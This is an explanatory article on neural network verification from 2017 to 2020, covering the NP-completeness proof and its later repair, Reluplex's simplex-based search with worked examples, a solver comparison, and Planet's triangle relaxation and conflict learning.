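# Neural network verification from 2017 to 2020: from Reluplex to DeepPoly and CROWN

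## What does it mean to verify a neural network, and why is it hard?

Neural network verification means proving mathematically how a trained network behaves on a whole region of inputs. Given a region and a condition on the outputs, a verifier tries to prove that every input in the region produces an output that meets the condition, or to find an input that does not. Testing can find such an input but cannot prove that none exists, because it checks only finitely many inputs and even a tiny region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many.

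Neural network verification is part of formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software. Researchers first tried these methods on neural networks in the early 2000s, mostly for avionics. In *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues trace the later revival of interest to the discovery of adversarial examples, which are very slightly altered inputs that a network misclassifies even though it classifies the originals correctly.

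The first verification tools for deep networks, in 2017, were exact solvers that split the problem into cases and worked through them. By 2020, many of the leading tools passed linear bounds through the network, which is much faster but can end without an answer. The change came partly from the difficulty of the problem itself.

### Networks, regions and properties

A feed-forward network consists of layers of neurons, and values flow through it in one direction. Each neuron in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant (its bias) and applies an activation function. In the networks that matter here the activation is the ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write the values of layer i as

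Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ),

where Wᵢ is a matrix of weights, Bᵢ is a vector of biases and the ReLU acts on each entry separately. The last layer usually leaves the ReLU out, so that outputs can be negative. In a typical image classifier the outputs are scores, one for each class, and the highest score decides the class.

A verification query combines a network f with an input region C and an output property P. The claim to prove is that f(x) satisfies P for every x in C (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, 2017). The paper's standard example is robustness, where C is an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around a training image, meaning all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. P requires the score of the correct class to be at least as high as every other score. A query can also cover a large range of operating conditions.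 For instance, Katz and colleagues worked with networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, and proved that these networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead.

A counterexample is an input in C whose output violates P. One way to search for a counterexample is to write the limits on the inputs, the equation of every layer, and the negation of P as constraints. Any solution to these constraints contains a counterexample, and if there is no solution, P is true.

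Bunel and colleagues also turn the query into a minimization. Suppose the property is a single inequality, c·y ≥ b, on the output vector y. They append a layer to the network that computes c·y − b, and look for the minimum of this new output over the region. If the minimum is negative, the input that produces it violates the property, and if it is positive, the property holds by that margin. Properties that join several inequalities with "and" or "or" can be handled the same way, because a unit that takes the maximum of its inputs can combine them into one number. Much of the later work depends on the fact that any reliable lower bound above zero proves the property, even if the exact minimum is unknown.

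### Proved, refuted or unknown

A verifier can return three answers: proved, refuted (with a counterexample) or unknown. It is *sound* if it never reports that a false property holds. Katz and colleagues define soundness slightly more strictly, requiring both "a counterexample exists" and "no counterexample exists" to be correct whenever the verifier reports them. In practice, users have to trust the verifier only when it reports that no counterexample exists, because they can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it.

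A *complete* verifier settles every query if it has enough time. An *incomplete* verifier may return "unknown", and more time may not help. It can still be sound, meaning that the property holds whenever the verifier reports "proved". But a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound and useless, so the value of an incomplete verifier depends on how often it reaches a verdict. A complete verifier may need more time than is practical, and if it hits its time limit, the result is no more informative than "unknown".

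A verification algorithm can be proven sound and complete, but the program that implements it may not be. Katz and colleagues prove that their method is sound and complete in exact arithmetic. Their program uses floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors, because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. They added checks to keep the accumulated error small, and they acknowledge that these checks do not guarantee soundness.

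### A network with two hidden neurons

Bunel and colleagues include in their appendix a network small enough to verify by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and computes

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)
y = −a − b.

The property to prove, y > −5, is true. One ReLU outputs the positive part of x₁ + x₂ and the other outputs the negative part with its sign reversed, so a + b = |x₁ + x₂|. Therefore y = −|x₁ + x₂|, which has a minimum of −4 over the region, at the corners (2, 2) and (−2, −2).

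A verifier cannot rely on finding such an identity in a network with hundreds of neurons. The simplest general method is interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron using only the previous layer's bounds. For a weighted sum, the lower bound uses the lower bounds of inputs with positive weights and the upper bounds of inputs with negative weights; the upper bound does the reverse. A ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero. This takes about as much computation as running the network a couple of times.

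In the example, x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂ both lie in [−4, 4]. So a and b lie in [0, 4], and y = −a − b lies in [−8, 0]. The bound of −8 is sound because y never falls below it, but it is too weak to prove y > −5. A verifier with no tighter bound would have to return "unknown".

For y to reach −8, a and b would both have to equal 4, which would require x₁ + x₂ to be both 4 and −4. Interval arithmetic misses this contradiction because it keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron and ignores that a and b depend on the same inputs. In a deeper network the error can grow, because each layer computes its intervals from intervals that are already too wide. Tighter relaxations, such as the triangle relaxation used in the solver Planet, keep some of the lost dependence but require more computation.

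### Stable and unstable neurons

A verifier can instead assume a state for every ReLU. A ReLU is *active* when its input is positive, and outputs that input, and *inactive* when its input is negative, and outputs zero. Once every state is fixed, the network is a linear function on the inputs that fit those assumptions. Finding its minimum is then a linear program, the optimization of a linear expression under linear constraints, which can be solved in polynomial time.

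The example has two ReLUs and so four combinations of states, with an input of exactly zero counting as either:

| State of a | State of b | Inputs that fit | y on these inputs | Minimum of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | −(x₁ + x₂) | −4 |
| inactive | active | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | −4 |
| active | active | x₁ + x₂ = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | x₁ + x₂ = 0 | 0 | 0 |

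No case goes below −4, which proves the property. The false bound of −8 came from allowing both neurons to be active and large at once. The case where both are active contains only the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, where both output zero.

A ReLU needs no such treatment if the bounds show that its input keeps one sign over the entire region. Such a neuron is *stable*, and a verifier can replace it with the identity or zero. Otherwise the neuron is *unstable*. Stability depends on the region as well as the weights. Over the full square, both neurons in the example are unstable. If x₁ and x₂ instead range over [1, 2], then x₁ + x₂ lies in [2, 4], a is always active, b is always inactive, and interval arithmetic gives the exact range of y, [−4, −2].

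A network with n unstable ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of ReLU states, and each combination is a separate linear program. Thirty unstable ReLUs allow about a billion combinations, and 300 allow about 10⁹⁰. Many combinations may not match any input, and a good solver discards these in bulk. But Katz and colleagues report that when a general-purpose solver has to enumerate the cases, their number grows exponentially in practice as well, which limits the approach to very small networks.

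### Why no shortcut is likely

The appendix of the Reluplex paper proves that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so a method that avoids the cases altogether is unlikely to work in general. A counterexample here is an input that satisfies given linear constraints and whose output satisfies others. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP.

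Katz and colleagues prove hardness by translating another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses. Each clause joins three terms with "or", each term is a true-or-false variable or its negation, and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. The translation gives the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and builds the formula out of small pieces known as gadgets:

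- The negation gadget computes 1 − x.
- The disjunction gadget takes the three terms of a clause and computes 1 − max(0, 1 − sum), where "sum" is the total of the three.
- The conjunction gadget adds up the outputs of all the disjunction gadgets.

The disjunction gadget outputs 1 if at least one of its three terms is true and 0 otherwise. It does this by computing 1 − ReLU(1 − sum), where the sum is the number of true terms. When all three terms are false, the sum is 0 and the output is 1 − 1 = 0. When one term is true, the sum is 1 and the output is 1. When all three are true, 1 − sum is −2, which the ReLU raises to 0, so the output is still 1. A formula with n clauses is therefore satisfiable exactly when some input of zeros and ones makes the gadget outputs add up to n. A fast method for deciding whether the network can reach n would thus also solve 3-SAT quickly.

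However, network inputs are real numbers, and the translation fails when they take fractional values. If every input is ½, each term is ½ whether or not the clause negates it, so each sum is 1½, each disjunction gadget outputs 1, and the total is n even if the formula is unsatisfiable. To exclude such inputs, Katz and colleagues added a gadget for each x between 0 and 1 that computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε, and required its output to lie between 0 and ε. They asserted that only values of x within ε of 0 or 1 would meet this requirement.

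Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that this assertion is false. At x = 2ε the gadget outputs 0, which the requirement allows, and every x between 0 and 1 also passes, including the problematic ½. Their replacement computes max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which equals |x − ½| − ½. This is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, so requiring an output of zero forces each input to be a truth value.

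Sälzer and Lange found a second gap in the other half of the proof, which must show that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues use the counterexample itself as the certificate, which can be checked by running it through the network. But a certificate must be short, and they don't show that, whenever counterexamples exist, at least one has coordinates that can be written in few enough digits. Guessing the state of every ReLU instead of the input fixes this. The guess takes one bit per neuron, and a linear program then decides whether any input fits it. The same argument shows that a short counterexample exists whenever there is any counterexample, because a solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution of polynomial size.

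The mistakes did not overturn the theorem. An earlier version of the same work, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021), states that there is no reason to doubt NP-completeness. It also notes that Katz and colleagues had by then published an extended version of their paper, which fixed the hardness half of the proof in a different way but still contained the gap about certificates.

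The repaired proof by Sälzer and Lange also shows that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive). The problem becomes solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, because this also limits the number of cases.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and practical networks aren't trained to encode 3-SAT formulas. Katz and colleagues find it encouraging that solvers for 3-SAT and related problems often perform reasonably on practical problems despite the same theoretical obstacle. The theorem does expose an asymmetry that affects every verification tool. A counterexample can be confirmed by running the network once, but no comparably short certificate is known for the absence of counterexamples, which is what a safety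 engineer usually wants to establish.

### Before 2017

Early attempts used general-purpose solvers and could handle only tiny networks. In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, verified a network with three hidden neurons that predicted one coordinate of a robot arm's position from the angles of its six joints. Its activation function was the logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve, which they covered with boxes so that the solver HySAT could reason about it. Whenever HySAT found a counterexample that the real network did not reproduce, they made the boxes narrower and tried again. They proved that the prediction always stays within ±0.575 metres, which is wider than the arm's safe range of ±0.35 metres. One check with boxes a hundredth of the initial width took about 27 hours. Pulina and Tacchella (2012) then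 extensively evaluated the SMT solvers of the time, which are general programs that combine logical case search with procedures for arithmetic. According to Katz and colleagues, these efforts reached only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Other researchers got further with ReLU networks by making drastic simplifications, such as considering only regions so small that every ReLU keeps one state. This avoids the case analysis but leaves most of the verification question unanswered. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues set out to verify had 300 ReLUs each.

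## How did Reluplex extend the simplex method to ReLU networks?

The aircraft networks had 300 ReLUs each, far too many for a solver that tries combinations of ReLU states one after another. Katz and colleagues therefore built a solver that puts off choosing a ReLU's state for as long as possible and often never has to choose. They called it Reluplex, for "ReLU with simplex", because it extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs.

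### Simplex as a search for a feasible point

A linear program consists of linear equations, a lower and an upper bound for each variable (either can be infinite), and usually a quantity to optimize. The simplex method first searches for values that satisfy the equations and bounds, then adjusts them to optimize that quantity. Reluplex needs only the first phase, because verification means checking whether any counterexample exists.

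The method divides the variables into two groups. The *non-basic* variables can change freely, and each *basic* variable has an equation that computes it from the non-basic ones. Together these equations form the *tableau*. Throughout the search every variable has a current value, and these values always satisfy the equations but may violate the bounds. Two operations move the search forward:

- An *update* changes the value of one non-basic variable and recomputes the basic variables that depend on it.
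- A *pivot* makes a basic variable non-basic and a non-basic one basic. It solves the basic variable's equation for the other variable and substitutes the result into the remaining equations. The values stay the same, and so does the set of solutions.

If a non-basic variable is out of bounds, an update moves it back. A basic variable cannot move directly, so the method pivots it with a non-basic variable that has room to move in the right direction, and then updates it. This may push another variable out of bounds, which the method must then fix. The search succeeds when every variable is within its bounds. If a basic variable is out of bounds and no variable in its equation can move in the direction needed to correct it, the search fails because the linear program has no solution.

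Katz (2018), in *Verification of Machine Learning Programs*, a set of lecture slides, demonstrates a failure on a tiny network without activation functions. The network has one input x, two hidden neurons p = x and q = −x, and the output y = p + q, which is always zero. The query asks for an x between 0 and 1 that makes y lie between 0.5 and 1. Each equation gets an extra variable whose bounds are both zero:

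e₁ = p − x
e₂ = q + x
e₃ = y − p − q

All values start at zero, so only y is out of bounds. Updating y to 0.5 also raises e₃ to 0.5. Pivoting e₃ with p and resetting e₃ to zero raises p and e₁ to 0.5. Pivoting e₁ with x and resetting e₁ raises x and e₂ to 0.5. By this point the substitutions have turned the equation for e₂ into

e₂ = y − e₁ − e₃.

To bring e₂ back to zero, y would have to decrease, but y is already at its lower bound of 0.5, and e₁ and e₃ must stay at zero. The method stops here, and this equation alone proves that the query has no solution, because the left side must be 0 and the right side is at least 0.5.

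### Two variables for each ReLU

A linear equation cannot express a ReLU. Reluplex gives each ReLU p two variables, pᵢₙ for its input and pₒᵤₜ for its output, and keeps a separate list of the pairs that should satisfy pₒᵤₜ = max(0, pᵢₙ). The equations of the previous layer use pᵢₙ, and those of the next layer use pₒᵤₜ. No equation links the two, so they may temporarily disagree, in the same way that a variable in the simplex method may temporarily be out of bounds. Reluplex has three ways of repairing a broken pair:

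- If pᵢₙ is non-basic, an update can set it to the value of pₒᵤₜ, provided that this value is not negative.
- If pₒᵤₜ is non-basic, an update can set it to max(0, pᵢₙ).
- If the variable that needs to change is basic, a pivot can make it non-basic first.

The search fixes all bound violations before it repairs pairs of variables that violate their ReLU constraint. Repairing a pair can push other variables out of bounds, so the solver may alternate between the two steps many times. It reports a solution only when every variable is within its bounds and every pair satisfies its ReLU constraint.

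Some pairs break repeatedly. Reluplex counts the updates and pivots it uses to repair each pair, and when the count reaches five, it splits the query on that ReLU. In one half, the ReLU is assumed to be active, so pᵢₙ ≥ 0 and pₒᵤₜ = pᵢₙ; in the other, it is assumed to be inactive, so pᵢₙ ≤ 0 and pₒᵤₜ = 0. Katz and colleagues chose five because it worked well in their experiments. A fixed limit also guarantees that the search ends, because each of the finitely many pairs gets only a few repairs before a split settles it, and known rules for choosing pivots prevent the simplex steps from cycling.

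A small SMT core tracks the splits and backtracks when a branch fails. *DeepSafe* (2017), a robustness-checking method that used Reluplex in its experiments, describes the solver as handling linear constraints eagerly and activation functions lazily. Splitting every ReLU at the start would also give a complete method, but it would require the 2ⁿ linear programs that Katz and colleagues wanted to avoid.

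### A query solved without a split

The worked example in the Reluplex paper is the lecture network with ReLUs on its two hidden neurons. Its equations are pᵢₙ = x, qᵢₙ = −x and y = pₒᵤₜ + qₒᵤₜ, and the extra variables e₁, e₂ and e₃ again belong to them in that order. The query is still x between 0 and 1 and y between 0.5 and 1. The network computes |x|, which equals x on these inputs, although the paper states that the output always equals the input.

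| Step | x | pᵢₙ | pₒᵤₜ | qᵢₙ | qₒᵤₜ | y | Remaining violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Update y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | e₃ = 0.5 |
| Pivot e₃ with pₒᵤₜ, reset e₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | p is broken |
| Repair p by updating pᵢₙ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | e₁ = 0.5 |
| Pivot e₁ with x, reset e₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | e₂ = 0.5 |
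| Pivot e₂ with qᵢₙ, reset e₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

The last row describes a real run of the network, in which an input of 0.5 produces an output of 0.5. Reluplex never had to assume a state for either ReLU. The search follows nearly the same path as it did in the network without activation functions, where it got stuck at e₂. With ReLUs, it can continue because qᵢₙ can fall to −0.5 while qₒᵤₜ stays at zero.

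### Why a proof usually needs splits

Repairs can lead to a counterexample, but they cannot prove that none exists, because an update only changes the current values and a pivot only rewrites the equations. Reluplex concludes that there is no solution only when the equations and bounds contradict each other. These do not include the link between a ReLU's input and output, so they form a relaxation of the problem, which only tighter bounds or splits can improve.

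The two-neuron network from the previous section computes a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) and y = −a − b for inputs between −2 and 2. To prove that y > −5, Reluplex would look for a solution with y ≤ −5. Until the ReLU constraints are enforced, the output variables aₒᵤₜ and bₒᵤₜ only have to lie between 0 and 4, so the relaxation allows y to be as low as −8.

Suppose the simplex steps arrive at aₒᵤₜ = 4 and bₒᵤₜ = 1, so y = −5. Repairing a by setting aᵢₙ to 4 forces x₁ + x₂ to be 4 and bᵢₙ to be −4, which does not fit bₒᵤₜ = 1. Repairing b by setting bᵢₙ to 1 forces x₁ + x₂ to be −1, which breaks a again. Such repairs could go on forever, so Reluplex splits when it reaches the limit of five.

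If Reluplex splits on a, aᵢₙ lies between 0 and 4 in the active case. Since bᵢₙ = −aᵢₙ, bᵢₙ lies between −4 and 0, so b outputs zero and y = −aₒᵤₜ ≥ −4. In the inactive case, a outputs zero and bᵢₙ lies between 0 and 4, so y = −bₒᵤₜ ≥ −4. Both cases contradict y ≤ −5, so Reluplex proves the property with one split and two cases, instead of the four cases in a full enumeration.

This argument relies on the equation bᵢₙ = −aᵢₙ, which can be derived from the network's original equations by pivoting. The original equation, bᵢₙ = −x₁ − x₂, gives only the range from −4 to 4, even after the split. A pivot that makes x₁ basic replaces x₁ with aᵢₙ − x₂ in the other equations, so the x₂ terms in the equation for bᵢₙ cancel. Pivoting can thus recover a dependence between neurons that layer-by-layer interval arithmetic loses.

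### Tighter bounds and fewer branches

During the search, Reluplex derives new bounds by applying interval arithmetic to the equations currently in the tableau. It keeps any bound that is tighter than the old one and can use it to tighten others. Once the bounds show that a ReLU is stable, Reluplex fixes its state without a split.

Ordinary simplex programs tighten bounds sparingly because the extra arithmetic takes time. Katz and colleagues found more frequent tightening worthwhile because every ReLU the solver can fix removes a possible split. Their program tightened the bounds of one variable after each pivot and went through the entire tableau once every few thousand pivots. They often observed that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs produced bounds that fixed all the others. For a network with 300 ReLUs, that means about 30 splits along a branch, and about a billion branches instead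 of 10⁹⁰ if they all end at that depth. In the 2018 lecture, Katz said that 20% of the ReLUs usually need a split.

Bound tightening also reveals contradictions, when a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound. The solver's simplest response is to undo the latest split and try its other half. Conflict analysis, a standard technique in SAT and SMT solvers, identifies which splits caused the contradiction. In Katz and colleagues' example, the solver has made eight nested splits when it discovers a contradiction that follows from the fifth. It can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth at once, without exploring their other halves, because the contradiction would appear there too.

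Katz and colleagues planned to improve conflict analysis, and other researchers have since worked on this. *DeepCDCL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a verifier based on conflict-driven clause learning, in which the solver records each contradictory combination of choices as a new constraint so that it never tries that combination again.

The appendix of the Reluplex paper describes another shortcut, which helps only in the search for counterexamples. If a ReLU's input can fall below zero by no more than a tiny ε, the solver can ignore the negative values and treat the ReLU as active. Any solution it then finds also solves the original query. If it finds none, the original query may still have a solution in which the ReLU's input is negative.

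### Rounding errors

A query on a large network can take millions of pivots, each of which multiplies and divides the tableau's coefficients. In exact arithmetic, the coefficients would be fractions whose numerators and denominators can grow very long, so the program uses floating-point arithmetic despite its rounding errors.

To measure the accumulated error, the program inserted the current values of the variables into the original tableau after every 5,000 pivots and added up the discrepancies. If the total exceeded 10⁻⁶, it rebuilt the current tableau from the original one. Rebuilding usually takes far fewer pivots than the search had made, so it introduces less error. Most of the experiments needed no more than two rebuilds.

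These checks do not guarantee soundness. Even when the total discrepancy at the current values is small, an earlier rounding error may have produced a slightly wrong bound, and a wrong bound can eliminate a branch that contains a counterexample. Katz and colleagues suggested that future versions could repeat the decisive steps in exact arithmetic or produce proofs that a separate program can check.

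### Eight queries and five other solvers

Katz and colleagues tested whether a special solver was necessary by comparing Reluplex with four SMT solvers (CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSat) and with Gurobi, a commercial optimizer. They picked two of the aircraft networks arbitrarily and wrote eight simple queries, each to check whether some output can reach a given value. All eight have solutions. Each solver had four hours per query.

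| Solver | Queries solved | Seconds per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 8, 2, 7, 7, 93, 4, 7, 9 |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Yices | 2 | 1, 37 |
| MathSat | 2 | 2040, 9780 |
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |

Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to their use of exact arithmetic and their lack of built-in support for ReLUs. Each ReLU was encoded as an if-then-else statement, so the solvers had to work through the cases.

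Gurobi was faster than Reluplex on the three queries it solved. According to its logs, it was quick when it could solve a query without case splits and ran out of time whenever it needed them. At the time, this looked like evidence that general optimizers could not handle ReLU networks and that a verifier needed a dedicated method for handling the activation function.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table because every query had a solution. The comparison therefore tested only how well the solvers find counterexamples, not whether they could prove a property, which is harder and is the main purpose of a complete verifier. Reluplex later proved several properties of the aircraft networks, but Katz and colleagues did not run the other solvers on those.

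The way they presented ReLUs to Gurobi may also have contributed to its failures. They wrote each query as a mixed-integer program, in which a variable z is 1 if a ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive. For a ReLU with input x and output y, the encoding includes in effect the constraints

y ≤ M·z and y ≤ x + M·(1 − z),

where M is "a very large positive constant". If z is 0, the first constraint forces y to be zero, and if z is 1, the second keeps y from exceeding x. But a solver for mixed-integer programs begins with a relaxation in which z can be a fraction. Take M to be a million and z to be ½. An input of x = 0 then allows any output from 0 to 500,000, although the true output is 0. Such a relaxation conveys almost nothing about the network until the solver has fixed z, so Gurobi had little to go on in choosing splits or discarding branches. Researchers who later gave optimizers tighter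 encodings got much better results.

### Later extensions

Katz and colleagues expected their approach to extend to other piecewise linear functions. In *Reluplex made more practical*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2020) adapted the algorithm to the Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of replacing them with zero. Marabou, the solver that succeeded Reluplex, continues the work most directly.

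Xu, Li and colleagues (2021) then turned to convolutional networks in *Conv-Reluplex*. These networks process an image with small sliding filters, shrink the result by pooling, and then classify it with ordinary layers.

Conv-Reluplex applies Reluplex only to the ordinary layers that follow the filters and pooling. It runs the network on an image, stores the features that reach those layers, and uses Reluplex to check all features within a distance δ of the stored ones. If Reluplex finds features that the network misclassifies, a second procedure tries to construct an image that would produce them, reversing the pooling with a simple rule and the filters with a linear program. When the linear program has no solution, Xu and colleagues discard the counterexample as spurious.

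In a test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Reluplex searched for misclassifications of an image of a 6. It found none at δ = 0.2, a misclassification as 5 at δ = 0.3, and misclassifications as both 5 and 8 at δ = 0.5. These distances apply to the features, so the results do not show how far the pixels can change before the network makes a mistake. The constructed images are visibly noisy, but people can still recognize the digits.

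The rule for reversing the pooling can also fail. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each small window of features. To match a new pooled value, the rule lowers any larger values in the window, but it never raises a value. If the window contains 1, 1, 5 and 6 and the new pooled value is 7, the rule changes nothing, and pooling the window still gives 6. An image constructed this way may therefore not produce the features that Reluplex found, so it has to go through the network again before it counts as a counterexample.

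Xu and colleagues also retrained the small network on some of their constructed images. Its accuracy on other images constructed the same way rose from 0% to 99.65%, while its accuracy on the original test images fell only from 94.98% to 94.89%. They acknowledge that the computation the underlying solver requires still limits them to verifying smaller networks, and that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, have too many neurons for it.

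## How did Planet combine a SAT solver with linear programming?

Planet, another exact solver from 2017, differs from Reluplex by choosing ReLU states from the start and using tight bounds to reject bad choices early. In *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Ehlers (2017) built it from MiniSat, a SAT solver, and GLPK, a free solver for linear programs. MiniSat proposes states for some of the ReLUs, and GLPK checks whether a counterexample could exist with those states. Planet also handles max-pooling directly, whereas Reluplex required rewriting each max-pooling neuron as several ReLUs.

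A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses. It assigns one variable at a time and works out what follows. For instance, if all but one of a clause's terms are false, the remaining one must be true. When it reaches a contradiction, it backtracks. Planet gives each ReLU one variable for "active" and one for "inactive", with clauses that make exactly one of them true. These clauses don't encode the network's weights, so Planet uses the linear program to determine which combinations of active and inactive ReLUs are impossible.

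### The triangle relaxation

In its linear program, Planet encloses the graph of each unstable ReLU in a convex region. Let c be the ReLU's input, with bounds l < 0 < u, and let d be its output. The graph runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points, so it must include the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). That line and the graph form a triangle, which three inequalities describe:

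d ≥ 0
d ≥ c
d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l)

The boundary of the third inequality is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which has slope u/(u − l). No smaller convex region contains the graph, because all three corners of the triangle lie on the graph. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, also call this relaxation optimal, but only for a single ReLU. A relaxation that considers several ReLUs together can be tighter.

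The triangle is closely related to the mixed-integer encoding that Katz and colleagues gave to Gurobi. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, start from a version of that encoding with the neuron's own bounds in place of the huge constant M:

d ≤ u·z and d ≤ c − l(1 − z).

If z can be a fraction, d is largest when its two upper limits are equal, at z = (c − l)/(u − l). Substituting this value gives the upper side of the triangle. With bounds of −4 and 4, an input of 0 allows outputs up to 2, compared with 500,000 when M is a million.

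In the two-neuron network from the first section, both ReLUs have inputs between −4 and 4, so the triangles give

a ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 4)/2
b ≤ (−x₁ − x₂ + 4)/2.

Adding these cancels x₁ and x₂ and leaves a + b ≤ 4, so y = −a − b ≥ −4. This proves y > −5 without splitting on a ReLU. Interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of only −8, and Reluplex needed to split on one ReLU.

The bound of −4 is exact here partly by luck. When x₁ + x₂ = 0, both neurons output zero, but the triangles also allow a = b = 2. This false point doesn't loosen the bound because it gives y = −4, which the network reaches at (2, 2). Bunel, Lu and colleagues use the same example and note that Planet finishes before it calls the SAT solver. They print a lower bound of −3, which must be a mistake because y can be −4.

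For a max-pooling neuron with inputs c₁ to cₖ and lower bounds l₁ to lₖ, Planet requires the output d to be at least as large as every input, and

d ≤ (c₁ + … + cₖ) − (l₁ + … + lₖ) + max(l₁, …, lₖ).

Ehlers calls these the tightest possible linear constraints, but Salman and colleagues point out that they are not optimal. For example, if two inputs lie between 0 and 1 and both equal 1, the formula allows an output of 2.

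### Tightening the bounds

The area of the triangle is −l·u/2, so halving both bounds shrinks it to a quarter. Planet therefore tightens the bounds before it starts searching. It first computes them with interval arithmetic and builds a linear program for the entire network. It then solves this program twice for each neuron, once to minimize the neuron's value and once to maximize it. The new bounds give smaller triangles, which can lead to tighter bounds in the next round. Planet stops tightening when the total change falls below 1.0, or after 5,000 updates if it has updated every neuron at least three times.

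These linear programs also include the negation of the property. The bounds then have to hold only for counterexamples, so they can be tighter than bounds that hold for every input in the region. If any of these linear programs has no solution, no counterexample exists and the property is proved.

Planet keeps its original triangles throughout the search. If a is inactive in the two-neuron network, b's output must equal its input, as in Reluplex's split. But Planet still uses the old triangle for b, which allows an output of 2 when the input is 0. Bunel and colleagues later rebuilt the relaxation for every subproblem in their own solvers and got much tighter bounds, especially on deeper networks.

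### Searching and learning from conflicts

After each choice, Planet looks for states that follow from it, starting with the fastest methods. The SAT solver first applies its clauses, and then Planet passes bounds through the network, which takes time proportional to the network's size. In Ehlers's example, a max-pooling neuron takes the larger of two ReLU outputs, one between 0 and 1.5 and the other between 0.1 and 2. If the SAT solver makes the first ReLU inactive, that ReLU outputs zero, so the max-pooling neuron must select the second.

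Planet solves a linear program only when these methods yield nothing more. The linear program uses the exact equations for every ReLU whose state is fixed and the triangle for every other ReLU. If it has no solution, Planet can reject every way of fixing the remaining states given the current choice. If it has a solution and all states are fixed, no triangles remain, so the solution is a real counterexample, apart from rounding errors.

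Like Reluplex, Planet uses conflict analysis to find which states caused a contradiction. It records them as a clause, and the fewer states the clause names, the more combinations it rules out. Planet finds these states by *elastic filtering*, a method from 1991:

1. It adds a slack variable to the constraints for each fixed state, which allows the solution to violate them at a cost.
2. It solves the linear program for the smallest weighted sum of the slacks.
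3. It sets the largest slack to zero, so that the corresponding state becomes strict again, and solves the program once more.
4. It repeats the third step until there is no solution. The states it has made strict are then impossible together.

Suppose the two-neuron network also has 20 neurons that do not affect y, and the query is whether y can be −3 or less. The SAT solver has fixed the states of all 22 neurons, with a and b both active. No input satisfies the query with these states, because a + b would be zero and the query requires at least 3. Elastic filtering might first find a slack of 3 on the constraint for a. Making that constraint strict moves the slack to the constraint for b, and making both strict leaves no solution. Planet then learns a clause that a and b cannot both be active. This clause excludes a quarter of all combinations of states, while a clause naming all 22 neurons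 would exclude only one combination out of about four million.

Planet also learns from linear programs that have a solution. It minimizes the total output of the undecided ReLUs, which tends to push their values onto the lower sides of the triangles, where they match the real ReLU. Planet stores the states of these neurons as compatible with the relaxation, so it doesn't have to solve another program if the SAT solver later chooses them. If the smallest total is above zero, at least one undecided ReLU must be active, and Planet adds this as a clause if the values of any max-pooling neurons are also correct.

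The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) includes a simplified version of Planet that separates the two solvers more completely. This version checks for conflicts only after an unmodified SAT solver has chosen every state. It is still sound and complete but less efficient, because it cannot reject a bad choice early.

Later verifiers also combine clause learning with bounds. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, did so in NeuralSAT. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, derive the clauses from proofs that a subproblem has no solution. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, reuse clauses between related queries, because a combination of states that is impossible within some distance of an input is also impossible within any smaller distance.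 Reusing clauses made their verifier up to 1.9 times as fast.

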